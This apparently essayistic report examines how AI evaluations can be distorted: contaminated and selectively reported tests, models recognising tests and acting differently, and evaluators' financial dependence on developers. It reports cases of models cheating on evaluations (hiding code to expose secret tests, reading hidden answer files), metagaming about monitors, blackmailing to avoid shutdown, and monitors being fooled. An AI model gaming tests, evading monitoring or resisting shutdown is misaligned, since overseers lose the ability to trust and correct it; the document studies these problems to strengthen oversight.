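The experiment shows what a developer could gain from the data, but not that Google or OpenAI used it this way. Most of the researchers work for Cohere, which has models on the same leaderboard and so has an interest in the outcome. They disclose this. Their main recommendations are to publish every score and limit private entries, which would apply to Cohere too.

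The same problem can affect safety tests. A developer that tests 20 intermediate versions of a model for deception could release the one with the best result and describe only that version in the system card. Some of the apparent improvement would then be due to luck.

### Safety tests that measured ability

*Safetywashing*, a 2024 paper by Richard Ren and colleagues, combined models' results on standard ability tests into a single score and found that results on many popular safety tests largely tracked it. A more capable model would do better on these safety tests even if nobody had worked on its safety, so its developer could present gains in ability as gains in safety.

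Newer tests focus more on behaviour that ability doesn't guarantee, such as whether a model deceives people or exceeds its instructions. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), the GPT-5.6 models are more capable than GPT-5.5 but went beyond what the user wanted more often in coding tasks, although rates remained low. Since the more capable models did worse, the test must measure something besides ability. Ulurmak and Kurban recommend that evaluators report capability, behaviour and openness separately, because a single safety score can hide a decline in one of them.

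One weakness of behaviour tests is that a model can easily decline to lie when it knows someone is watching, whereas knowing this doesn't help it fix a difficult bug.

### Models that recognise a test

In a joint project published in September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI trained models not to act covertly, for instance by secretly breaking rules. Covert actions became much rarer, but as training went on, the models also mentioned being in a test more often in their written reasoning. Some of the improvement might therefore have come from the models learning to spot tests.

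Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment on whether evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, changes its behaviour. The researchers edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model. When they removed its remarks about tests, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such remarks, it fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. This is the best evidence that evaluation awareness can distort a safety test, because the researchers changed the remarks directly instead of only observing a correlation.

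Counting how often a model says it is being tested probably understates how often it notices. Anthropic examined the internal activity of its Mythos Preview model and found signs of unspoken evaluation awareness in 6.5% of cases, while the model mentioned it in only 0.8%. A newer technique that translates a model's internal activity into words detected such signs 16% of the time. These methods can misread the activity, so the exact rates are uncertain. Apollo Research, which wants outside evaluators to have access to models' internal activity, argues that they should now assume every test done without it is affected. That may go too far, but it's reasonable to stop treating a model's silence about a test as proof that it hasn't noticed.

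OpenAI measures a broader behaviour called metagaming, in which a model reasons about how someone will grade, reward or monitor it. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the GPT-5.6 models, did this more than GPT-5.5 on a set of alignment tests, especially when researchers gave it impossible coding tasks. OpenAI suggests that evaluators treat such results like those of a contaminated test. During training, metagaming rose slightly on average across the training tasks but fell considerably on some of the tests. A fall is hard to interpret because the model may still reason this way without writing it down.

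GPT-5.6 Sol also cheated when METR (2026) tried to measure its time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In one task the model hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the secret tests, and in another it extracted the expected answer from hidden files. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. The final estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating attempts.

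| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, which makes sense if the question is how much honest work a model can do. For a threshold on dangerous capabilities, that choice could understate the danger, since a model that breaks into its own test has shown a skill that matters. METR did not consider any of the three figures reliable. It concluded that the model had not reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement, but it based this on other scores supplied by OpenAI and on the long-term trend. (OpenAI also had to approve METR's post.)

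METR found the obvious cheating slightly reassuring, because OpenAI had detected similar behaviour internally and told METR about it. It would worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, because training might have taught that model to hide its misbehaviour. METR says evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems to tell whether a model had improved or just become harder to catch.

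Researchers disagree about how serious the problem already is. NPR quotes Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote that "we are losing the ability to evaluate" models when they believe nobody is watching. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, is more optimistic. He told NPR there is fairly strong evidence that current models don't game their tasks to pursue any long-term goal. Both could be right, since a model can cheat on a task without having a long-term goal.

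### Can a model pass alignment tests without becoming aligned?

In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared ways of training Claude Sonnet 4 not to do such things. They first generated thousands of scenarios similar to the test and trained the model on examples in which an AI behaved well.

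Misbehaviour on the test fell from 22% to 15%. It fell to about 3% when the training examples also gave ethical reasons for behaving well, and to about 1% with a larger set of examples. But training on test-like scenarios did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits that the researchers had kept out of training, so anyone who looked only at the test would have wrongly thought the problem was nearly solved. Kutasov and colleagues call the approach risky because it removes little misalignment and makes the rest harder to detect.

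Other training generalised better. The researchers wrote conversations in which the model advises a user facing an ethical dilemma. These looked nothing like the blackmail test, but training on them reduced misbehaviour on it just as much, with about one twenty-eighth of the material. It also produced the best overall result in an automated audit.

Anthropic's released models show a similar pattern. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the test-like scenarios, and the model's blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations unlike its training, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had not trained on those scenarios. The two models differ in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the controlled experiments.

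OpenAI is less optimistic about one of Anthropic's other methods. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on documents about the values Anthropic wants Claude to have, together with stories about well-behaved AIs, cut blackmail from 65% to 19%. In March 2026, OpenAI reported on a similar idea in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*. The company trained one copy of a model on 230,000 documents about AIs behaving well and another on the same number about AIs behaving badly. A third copy got neither set, and all three then had the same training in reasoning.

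The copies differed as expected on multiple-choice questions about scenarios like those in the documents. On more realistic conversations, the good and bad documents had mostly similar effects, and in one test the copy trained on bad behaviour did better. On agentic tasks, the three copies did about equally well on average.

The two results don't necessarily conflict. OpenAI used fictional scenarios from an earlier study and left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents. Anthropic's documents explained a particular set of values in detail. Both companies found that good results close to the training material poorly predicted behaviour elsewhere.

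OpenAI also says that training on such documents might teach a model to recognise tests rather than to behave better. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* makes a similar argument about training on test-like scenarios. If a developer generates its training scenarios and its tests in much the same way, the model may learn to recognise what they have in common. Anthropic's held-out audits reduce this concern but don't remove it, because they are also artificial and a model might recognise them too. On present evidence, training on close copies of an alignment test damages the test more than it improves the model. It is still unclear whether broader training makes models aligned or only makes their misalignment harder to detect.

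### What the remedies cost

All the main remedies make a test harder to prepare for, and each has a price.

| Remedy | Reproducibility | Fairness to the developer | Public scrutiny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out items | Only those who hold the items can repeat the test | The developer can't point out a faulty item | Outsiders must trust whoever holds the items |
| Refreshed tests | Scores from different editions are hard to compare | A later model may get harder items | Good, if evaluators publish old items |
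| Unannounced checks | Conditions vary from one check to the next | The developer can't correct a bad set-up in advance | Good afterwards, if evaluators publish what they did |
| Contamination checks | Good while the model remains available | A false alarm can damage a company's reputation | Limited unless outsiders can search the training data |
| Evidence from real use | Outsiders can't repeat it with private conversations | Companies with riskier users look worse | Poor, because the developer holds the records |
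| Open-ended investigation | Two investigators may find different things | The developer doesn't know the criteria in advance | Readers must rely on the investigator's judgement |

Keeping test questions unpublished is the most direct answer to contamination. OpenAI already uses two unpublished sets to judge whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon. One has only 60 questions. GPT-5.6 Terra, a smaller model in the GPT-5.6 family, scored 84.1% on it when OpenAI counted refusals as correct, against an expert benchmark of 80%. With so few questions, luck could easily explain a four-point difference. A larger set would help, but experts have to write every question.

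Secrecy can also hide a test's flaws. OpenAI's engineers found the flaws in SWE-bench Verified by reading the items and the tests used to grade answers. If a secret test had the same flaws, it could reject correct answers for years, and the developer would have no way to show it.

Keeping a test secret doesn't guarantee that it is neutral either. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) examines the risks of private organisations running leaderboards whose workings are partly hidden. Its examples include Scale AI, whose main business has been preparing training data for developers. The organisation that holds the test questions may also depend on a developer for money. OpenAI, for example, funded the mathematics test FrontierMath.

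Held-out test questions don't stay secret for long. When an evaluator tests a model on the developer's servers, the developer receives the questions. Singh and colleagues note that developers who hosted their own models for Chatbot Arena could collect every question visitors asked those models. An evaluator therefore needs the developer to promise not to keep the questions, or must treat them as exposed after one round.

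Refreshed tests deal with this by replacing items regularly. LiveBench, for example, draws its questions from recent sources. But Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the questions Chatbot Arena sent them in December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025. Tests can also quickly lose their ability to separate the best models. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a study of 60 tests in which 42.9% of those less than two years old could barely do so, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. Evaluators may need new items every few months, and should also give them to some older models so that they can compare editions.

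Unannounced checks would work best on models that are already public. An evaluator could open ordinary accounts and mix test questions with everyday requests, so that neither the company nor the model could easily tell them apart. The company might block the accounts if the questions looked dangerous, so it would need to agree in advance to allow checks without knowing when they would come. Unannounced checks are much harder before release, because the company has to hand over the model. At present, evaluators are usually the ones who get little warning. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice.

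Contamination checks require few enough resources to run routinely, but they're better at detecting contamination than at ruling it out. If a model can recite the answer to a test item, that is definite evidence it has seen the item, but a model that can't recite the answer may have seen it too. Landgrebe and Smith cite a review of 55 studies that found no method reliable across every kind of contamination, level of access and stage of training.

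Developers can also use real conversations instead of artificial tests. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5 and had the new model write a new final reply to each. It then used automated labels to estimate how often the new model would break the rules, and predicted about 8.6 harassing replies per 100,000. When OpenAI checked the method by simulating GPT-5.5 in the same way, the estimates typically differed from that model's actual record by a factor of about 1.2. The new model also did very little metagaming in these conversations, presumably because they were real.

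This approach measures common problems well but can miss rare ones. If a model does something catastrophic once in a million replies, a sample of 100,000 has about a 90% chance of missing it. Old conversations also can't show how people will use abilities that earlier models lacked. Still, this is the nearest equivalent to the fuel logs that exposed the flaws in European car tests, although here the AI developer keeps the records.

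Open-ended investigation is the best way to find things nobody thought to test for. METR learned more from how GPT-5.6 Sol cheated than from its score. An investigator can follow up a suspicious result, change the scenario and see whether the behaviour persists. Developers also can't train for questions that haven't been written yet. But the findings depend heavily on who is investigating. Evaluators can limit this dependence by publishing their transcripts where it's safe and letting the developer reply.

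### Secret first, public later

Evaluators could keep a test secret until they have used it, then make it public. From the start, they could publish the method and some sample items, and let independent experts look for faults in the secret ones. Before testing, they could publish a cryptographic hash of the full set, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered an item. Afterwards, they could release all the items and every score, including those of versions the developer never launched. Anyone could then check the test, and developers could train on the old items without affecting the next round.

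Writing new test items for every round would be expensive. Evaluators on a limited budget should probably spend it first on tests of behaviour, where a leaked item can make a dangerous model look safe. Some questions about biological weapons would have to stay secret permanently, because publishing them could help the people the safeguards are meant to stop. For those questions, the public would have to rely on an evaluator who has seen them and doesn't depend on the developer.

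## How do outside evaluators come to depend on the companies they evaluate?

Evaluators who have seen a developer's confidential material nearly always have some tie to a developer. Some charge fees, others use computing power that the developer donates, and almost all need permission to test a model before its release. These ties create a conflict of interest because the evaluator can gain or lose from its own conclusion, but they don't prove that the conclusion is biased. There is plenty of evidence of conflicts in AI evaluation and very little of biased findings, partly because conflicts appear in accounts and contracts, while bias may be an omission that leaves no record.

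### Tracing the money

The 2026 study *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* matched every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards to the organisation behind it and to that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% were internal, leaving about 166 outside evaluations, or just over two per card. The same few outside organisations appear in the cards of several developers, and some receive money from developers they help to evaluate.

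The study also compared the concentration of funding with what chance alone would produce, because even random giving looks uneven. Suppose 20 evaluators each draw one funder at random from a list of ten. An even split would give every funder two evaluators, but the busiest funder will typically have about four. It would therefore be unsurprising for one funder to support four evaluators, but support for twelve would need an explanation. In the real data, a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources kept recurring, and funding was significantly more concentrated than chance would produce.

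The test makes luck an unlikely explanation, but that shows little because nobody expects funders to choose at random. A few enthusiasts often provide most of the money in a young field, so the test can't distinguish a plan to control evaluators from a shortage of interested donors.

The map also covers only the ties that evaluators and funders disclose, and many disclosures have gaps. Epoch AI, a research nonprofit that tracks AI progress and builds tests, lists its donors and clients in *Support us*, but it leaves out donations below $70,000 and may leave out paid work worth less than $30,000. METR sorts information, including some about its funding and its relationships with developers, into six levels of confidentiality (*How we protect confidential information*, 2026). Adan and colleagues had to judge evaluators' independence from outward signs because the contracts were not public.

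If some payments are undisclosed, more evaluators take money from developers than the map shows. The effect on the concentration result is harder to guess, because the hidden money could come from the usual funders or from new ones.

### Who gets invited

Developers can influence the published record by choosing which evaluators to invite. Suppose ten honest evaluators would give the same model safety scores between 55 and 75 because their methods differ. A developer that knows how they tend to score could invite the three most lenient. Every published score would be honest, but their average would be higher than the average of all ten.

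A developer may also want some results to look alarming. Leicht points out in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that a finding of dangerous skill at hacking or planning also advertises a powerful model. Developers can promote such findings by choosing what access to give evaluators and which results to feature in system cards. A report of frightening abilities therefore doesn't necessarily show that the evaluator is independent.

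Access also affects which companies get a report at all. METR lists 15 reports, going back to 2023, on the abilities of particular models. It produced twelve in partnership with the models' developers, OpenAI or Anthropic. The other three had no company involvement and covered Chinese models, from DeepSeek or the Qwen family, that anyone could download. An American company that keeps its models on its own servers and doesn't invite METR can mostly stay off this list, though METR also tests some public models for its other research.

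### Fees and the next contract

Apollo Research wants developers to pay. In Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it argues that evaluators deserve fair compensation, as in larger and older industries, and that it generally asks for the market rate. It has four rules to protect its work:

- It refuses pay that depends on the result.
- It refuses grants and investments, outside its evaluation contracts, from organisations that it evaluates or expects to evaluate.
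- It keeps staff with a financial interest in a company off that company's evaluation.
- It turns down work that would misrepresent its research.

Other evaluators have proposed minimum conditions for the whole field that also cover result-dependent pay and staff conflicts, as Dave and colleagues note.

These rules should stop a developer from buying a particular verdict. They do less about an evaluator's hope of being hired again. Suppose that a developer normally renews an evaluator's contract with a probability of 90%. The evaluator can then expect nine more contracts on average:

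0.9 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 9

Suppose that a critical report cuts the chance of the next renewal to 60%, and that later renewals go back to 90%. The expected number becomes:

0.6 × (1 + 9) = 6

An evaluator can lose three contracts because it wrote a critical report, even if no payment depended on a result. An evaluator that charges nothing can similarly lose the access it needs to the developer's next model.

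In CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked whether an auditor's business would "dry up" after an unfavourable report. Andrew Freedman, who runs the policy nonprofit Fathom, warned that evaluators who depend on large developers for revenue could start "rubber-stamping". Freedman has a stake in the argument, because Fathom promotes a scheme in which governments would license evaluators.

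A large or well-funded evaluator can more easily afford to lose a client. Vals AI, a for-profit company that tests models on industry-specific tasks, announced $40 million of new funding in August 2026. That gives it some freedom to displease a customer, but its investors will presumably want more customers. Accenture is far larger and could easily survive without Anthropic's evaluation fees. But it also promotes Anthropic's tools to businesses, so an unwelcome finding could put that relationship at risk too. Anthropic said that it would pay Accenture directly because the work was urgent, and that funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

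### OpenAI and FrontierMath

The FrontierMath dispute shows how a developer's money can damage trust in a test even if nobody has falsified a score. OpenAI paid Epoch AI to develop FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them. Epoch disclosed OpenAI's funding only around then, and some mathematicians who had written problems hadn't known about it.

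In January 2025 Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, publicly acknowledged the mistake. He said that Epoch's contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership earlier, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder for permission to tell its contributors. OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions, but not to a held-out set. It had agreed only verbally not to train on the material it could access.

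OpenAI had therefore paid for a test, seen most of the answers and announced a record score, while the people who could have objected didn't know the relevant facts. This doesn't prove that OpenAI trained on the problems. Epoch later ran its own test of the public version of o3 and published a score of about 10%. It offered several innocent explanations for the gap between the scores, including that OpenAI had used more computing power. The episode is good evidence of a conflict of interest and a failure of disclosure, but it is evidence against bias, since Epoch published a much lower score than its funder had.

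Epoch AI now promises to disclose research sponsorship and any agreement that gives a company access to its data. When it chooses partners, it also considers whether it will have full editorial control over anything it publishes. But it still works for the companies whose models it tests, and lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI among its clients. Its work with OpenAI in 2026 included an audit of FrontierMath's data. OpenAI probably has useful feedback on faulty problems, but its scores and its competitors' scores depend on which problems Epoch corrects.

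### METR's free tokens

METR is funded mainly by donations and avoids depending on fees by accepting no compensation for its assessments. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office. METR also says in *Why donate?* that it does not accept donations made or directed by employees of leading AI companies.

METR's founder, Beth Barnes, wrote in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that METR was open to gifts from individual employees of AI developers, provided that they were not senior decision-makers and that such gifts stayed below half of its funding. She gave this as an example of METR's conflicting incentives. METR no longer accepts such gifts.

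Her other example, free access to developers' models, still applies. Several developers provided METR with free access for general research even when it was not evaluating them. METR uses the free tokens (the units of text developers use to measure model usage) for evaluations, research and engineering, so a company that stopped supplying them would disrupt much more of METR's work than its next report on that company's model.

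Donors could replace some of this help. In July 2026, the philanthropic organisation Coefficient Giving gave Epoch AI $600,000 for computing. But a donor can't buy access to an unreleased model if its developer refuses. METR wrote in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, an earlier account of its position, that it had tried informal pre-release tests with Anthropic, OpenAI and others but had no formal commitments from them. Kalkar and colleagues write that independent evaluation still relies on the goodwill of a few companies, and that even unpaid evaluators can face restrictions on what they report.

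METR accepts in its conflict-of-interest policy that some of these problems will remain. It says it reduces conflicts where it can and discloses the rest in the assessments they affect. Readers can then discount a finding, but they can't tell from the disclosure alone how much to discount it.

METR has much more money than it used to. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. CNBC compared this with the $13.6 million in contributions that METR reported to the US tax authorities for 2024. The comparison probably overstates how much METR's yearly income has grown, because donors may pay a commitment over several years. In October 2024, METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* announced about $17 million from a single funding initiative, more than the contributions METR reported for that whole year.

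The new money makes it easier for METR to keep refusing a company's cash, but the company is no more likely to share its next model. METR also needs people, and it had fewer than 50 full-time staff in October 2026. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that Barnes told Business Insider METR was struggling to hire enough researchers despite its fundraising.

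Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to explain what they see inside a company. In autumn 2026 OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said publicly that they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni says that former colleagues are now afraid to speak to outsiders. If he is right, evaluators will learn less even with the same formal access.

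### What METR left out

METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, gives the most detailed account by any evaluator of how this dependence affected its work. METR first wrote a private report for each of the four participating companies. It sent them a draft of the public report a week before publication and made minor changes to improve accuracy or add information. METR considered this an improvement on earlier agreements, which required it to submit some reports for approval.

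Because companies could leave the exercise silently, they could have affected its result without changing the report's text. If a fifth company had joined and then left after seeing an embarrassing private draft, readers would not know, and the remaining companies would make the industry look better than it is. The agreement allowed this, though there is no evidence that it happened.

METR also set "a relatively high bar" for contesting redactions, which it attributes partly to the need for good working relationships. Companies removed several interesting details that supported the report's main claims. METR told readers about a redaction only if it judged the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it admits that this judgement was subjective.

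METR also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies. A commenter on METR's online summary describes the omission of unflattering claims as a way of preserving relationships, and concludes that evaluators need the relationship more than companies need the evaluation. That conclusion is plausible, but the commenter overstates what METR admitted, which was that it left out some weak and marginal claims. METR's account doesn't establish whether it would have held a flattering claim to the same standard.

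METR stands by its conclusions "even in light of these considerations" and says the companies redacted nothing important to those conclusions beyond what the report notes. It also accepts that the exercise "was not designed to provide robust accountability" and wants clearer standards for what companies must disclose.

METR's main conclusion was certainly unflattering to the companies. It found that AI agents inside them plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR's decision not to compare the companies seems more likely to have limited what readers could learn about each one than to have softened this conclusion. A company can more easily ignore a finding about the whole industry than one showing that its monitoring is worse than a rival's, so METR gave up some of the public pressure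 that an index tries to create.

### When evaluators share a donor

Evaluators that refuse developers' money often have the same donors. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, paid for the development of several tests of AI agents. According to Open Philanthropy, the British and American government institutes used LAB-Bench, Cybench and METR's tasks to test Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. Both governments were therefore relying on tests connected to one philanthropic programme. Even if the donor never interferes, evaluators are more likely to share blind spots, because there may be no test for a danger the donor underestimates.

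Epoch AI depends especially heavily on this donor. Adding up the donations for which Epoch gives amounts produces a total of about $50 million since 2022, of which Coefficient Giving provided about 96%. (The total leaves out small donations and the companies' payments for contract work.)

Large grants can also make an evaluator's income very uneven. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, an essay on the funding of AI safety organisations, reports that Redwood Research's revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024. Redwood still spent $2.9 million that year, drawing on its savings. These figures may exaggerate the fall, because nonprofits often record a multi-year grant all at once. But an organisation that relies on a few large donors still has good reason to consider what those donors want.

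Some critics connect these donors to Anthropic. Xataka's *Qué es y quién está detrás de METR* notes that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, is married to Holden Karnofsky. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* adds that Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy and joined Anthropic's technical staff in January 2025. It finds no evidence that his job at Anthropic influenced any grant.

The evaluators' own records are a better guide than the essay, whose funding figures are unreliable. The essay gives $336 million both as the donor's spending on AI safety since 2017 and as its spending on all causes since 2011. It also describes a charitable pledge worth up to $37.8 billion as roughly seven times that sum, when the pledge is more than 100 times as large.

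Those records support a narrower claim than the critics make. METR's donor list doesn't name Coefficient Giving, but the list is incomplete, and Open Philanthropy appears to count METR's tasks among the tests it helped to fund. The list does include grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund. According to the essay, one of that fund's backers is Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. Epoch's records show $600,000 from Tallinn himself and the much larger sums from Coefficient Giving. The connection through Karnofsky is therefore much more relevant to Epoch than to METR, although the press raised it about METR. Xataka cautions that this connection doesn't mean the Amodeis fund METR.

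Indirect funding from Anthropic could become a bigger problem. The essay reports that all seven of Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, without naming recipients. METR's rule would block a direct gift. But METR also receives money from pooled funds, where many people contribute and someone else chooses the recipients. Read literally, the rule would allow an Anthropic employee's money to reach METR this way, as long as the employee didn't direct it there. METR could close this gap by asking pooled funds to exclude such money from their grants to METR.

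### Staff, shares and takeovers

METR recruits from the companies it evaluates. Barnes worked at OpenAI and DeepMind before she founded METR. Xataka names two recent arrivals, Joe Benton from Anthropic and Josh Engels from DeepMind. Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026) reports that METR's closeness to large AI companies has drawn criticism.

These moves are awkward but also useful, because someone who has trained models at a developer knows where its safety argument is likely to be weak. Barnes argues that METR has to hire people who might otherwise work for developers, because those companies' arguments increasingly depend on details of how they train their models. She also describes the salaries AI companies offer as "skyrocketing". An evaluator's staff may therefore be assessing former colleagues and companies they might later work for.

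Former employees may still own shares in the company they left. Apollo Research's rule about staff with a financial interest addresses this, but it can't do much about friendship or the hope of a future job. Excluding every former employee of a developer may also leave a small evaluator with nobody who understands that developer's systems.

An organisation can have a financial interest too. Epoch AI invests some of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks as part of a diversified portfolio. It argues that any gains would give it more money in the scenarios where its work matters most. This is a sensible hedge, but it means that Epoch's savings may grow when the companies it measures do well. An evaluator with the same aim could hold a broad fund that excludes developers and their main suppliers, though this would be a weaker hedge.

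For-profit evaluators face an additional temptation because a developer could buy them. A takeover would be easy to see, but the hope of one could influence an evaluator for years beforehand, since its founders and investors would have a reason to stay on good terms with likely buyers. Apollo's published rules bar investments from companies it evaluates outside its contracts, but don't mention a sale of Apollo itself. A nonprofit such as METR has no shareholders to buy out, although a developer could still hire its best researchers.

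### How much evidence of bias is there?

Clear evidence shows that dependence has changed how evaluators behave. Epoch AI's contract kept it from revealing who had paid for a test, and METR admits that its need for good relationships influenced which redactions it contested. Neither case shows an evaluator reaching a conclusion that it didn't believe.

Some evidence suggests that evaluators can criticise companies they depend on. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that the risk from its models automating research was very low, and concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this. METR had relied partly on non-public material from Anthropic, which could have refused to share anything next time. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) also describes how a METR researcher working inside Anthropic disabled or fooled existing systems for monitoring AI agents "with modest effort".

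Anthropic let METR keep its access. It later gave six METR researchers access to its internal systems similar to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. An evaluator can evidently criticize a company and keep its access, at least when the company wants to be seen working with a critic.

These examples are still a poor basis for estimating how often bias occurs. Evaluators publish some unfavourable findings, but outsiders can't count the ones they soften or abandon. A company may tolerate criticism of an argument in a report more readily than a finding that would delay a valuable product. The companies most likely to punish criticism may also never invite an evaluator in.

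METR's publications can't show whether working with a company changes the tone of its reports. Its partnership reports cover OpenAI and Anthropic, and its reports without company involvement cover DeepSeek and Qwen, so any difference in tone could come from the models rather than the partnerships.

A fairer test would give 20 teams the same model and the same evidence. Ten teams, chosen at random, would know that the developer was considering them for further paid work, and the rest would know they could never work for it. If the first ten consistently reported less risk, the difference would be a direct estimate of how much the hope of future work biases findings. Researchers have experimented with auditors' pay in other industries, but there doesn't seem to be a comparable study of AI evaluators.

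## What can evaluators working inside the companies see and publish?

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the AI industry to slow down and proposed that outside evaluators work inside the leading companies. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised to give evaluators "employee-like access" too. Amodei had METR in mind as a suitable evaluator, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Evaluators with that access could check a company's claims against its own records, which nobody can do from a system card.

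The companies and the evaluators still had to agree on what the evaluators could publish. In October Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over this because they feared that published findings could reveal trade secrets. The same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence about risk. If a new training method makes a company's models improve twice as fast, its rivals would want to know, and so would anyone judging whether the company's safeguards can keep up.

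METR proposed its own terms on 14 October. According to Reuters, it wanted private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about any redactions or limits on access. METR evidently expected some redactions, since it asked companies to disclose them rather than avoid them. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that METR also wrote that month that outside researchers should ideally be able to use a company's code and infrastructure much as an employee studying similar questions would.

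### Anthropic's three tiers

The next day Anthropic set out its terms for the six METR researchers, who have company hardware, office space and access like that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff may share information with the researchers as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk. The researchers still cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture (internal design) of Anthropic's models.

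Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies and could leak it, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic says it will generally try to share such details after an internal review if the stakes justify it. The other two exclusions could also matter. Customers' conversations are some of the best evidence of how often safeguards fail in ordinary use. If lawyers investigate an incident, their findings may be privileged, so the METR team might never see the most candid account of what went wrong.

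Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about its risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions only in narrow, predefined categories. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, without revealing what was removed. A company that cuts an embarrassing passage therefore risks a public complaint, though readers won't be able to judge whether the complaint is fair.

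So far only METR has these terms. Anthropic is building three tiers of access:

1. Evaluators in the first tier investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
2. Evaluators in the second tier receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, which they can challenge publicly.
3. Evaluators in the third tier have access like an employee's and similar publication rights to those in the second.

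SecureBio is in the first tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, and Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom afterwards. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, which is Accenture's AI business, and has had early talks with Hugging Face.

Anthropic has set four conditions for anyone who evaluates its most advanced models: expertise, independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish. Clubic reports that independence rules out owning shares in the company or depending on it financially or operationally. SecureBio currently needs permission to publish, so it doesn't meet the condition on freedom to publish. METR comes much closer, but it uses free tokens from AI companies in its research, which looks like operational dependence. On a strict reading, Anthropic doesn't yet have an evaluator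 that meets all four conditions.

The METR team also has to keep its material from the rest of METR, even from researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. This restriction makes leaks less likely, and Anthropic would probably have shared less without it. But it leaves six people to interpret everything they find with little help from colleagues, including any who have seen how another developer handles the same problem.

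### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November. It had signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research and two other research labs, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that OpenAI linked the programme to its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that AI companies signed in September. Each assessor has a specific job:

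- **Apollo Research** will put a team of six inside OpenAI for four months. It will assess whether models could covertly work against their developer's intentions and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- **METR** will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns from rewards. The two have also preliminarily agreed on an assessment of OpenAI's monitoring.
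- **Transluce** will look for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs on its models late in training.
- **Goodfire** specialises in interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. It will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs.

Unlike the other evaluators, Goodfire has OpenAI's own researchers as its main audience, although it will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, writes that this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal counts in Goodfire's favour, but the episode shows that a developer could realistically buy an evaluator.

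The agreement with Apollo is the most detailed. Apollo will assess four claims:

1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developer's intentions.
2. Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
3. Models have not attempted it while OpenAI used them internally.
4. OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

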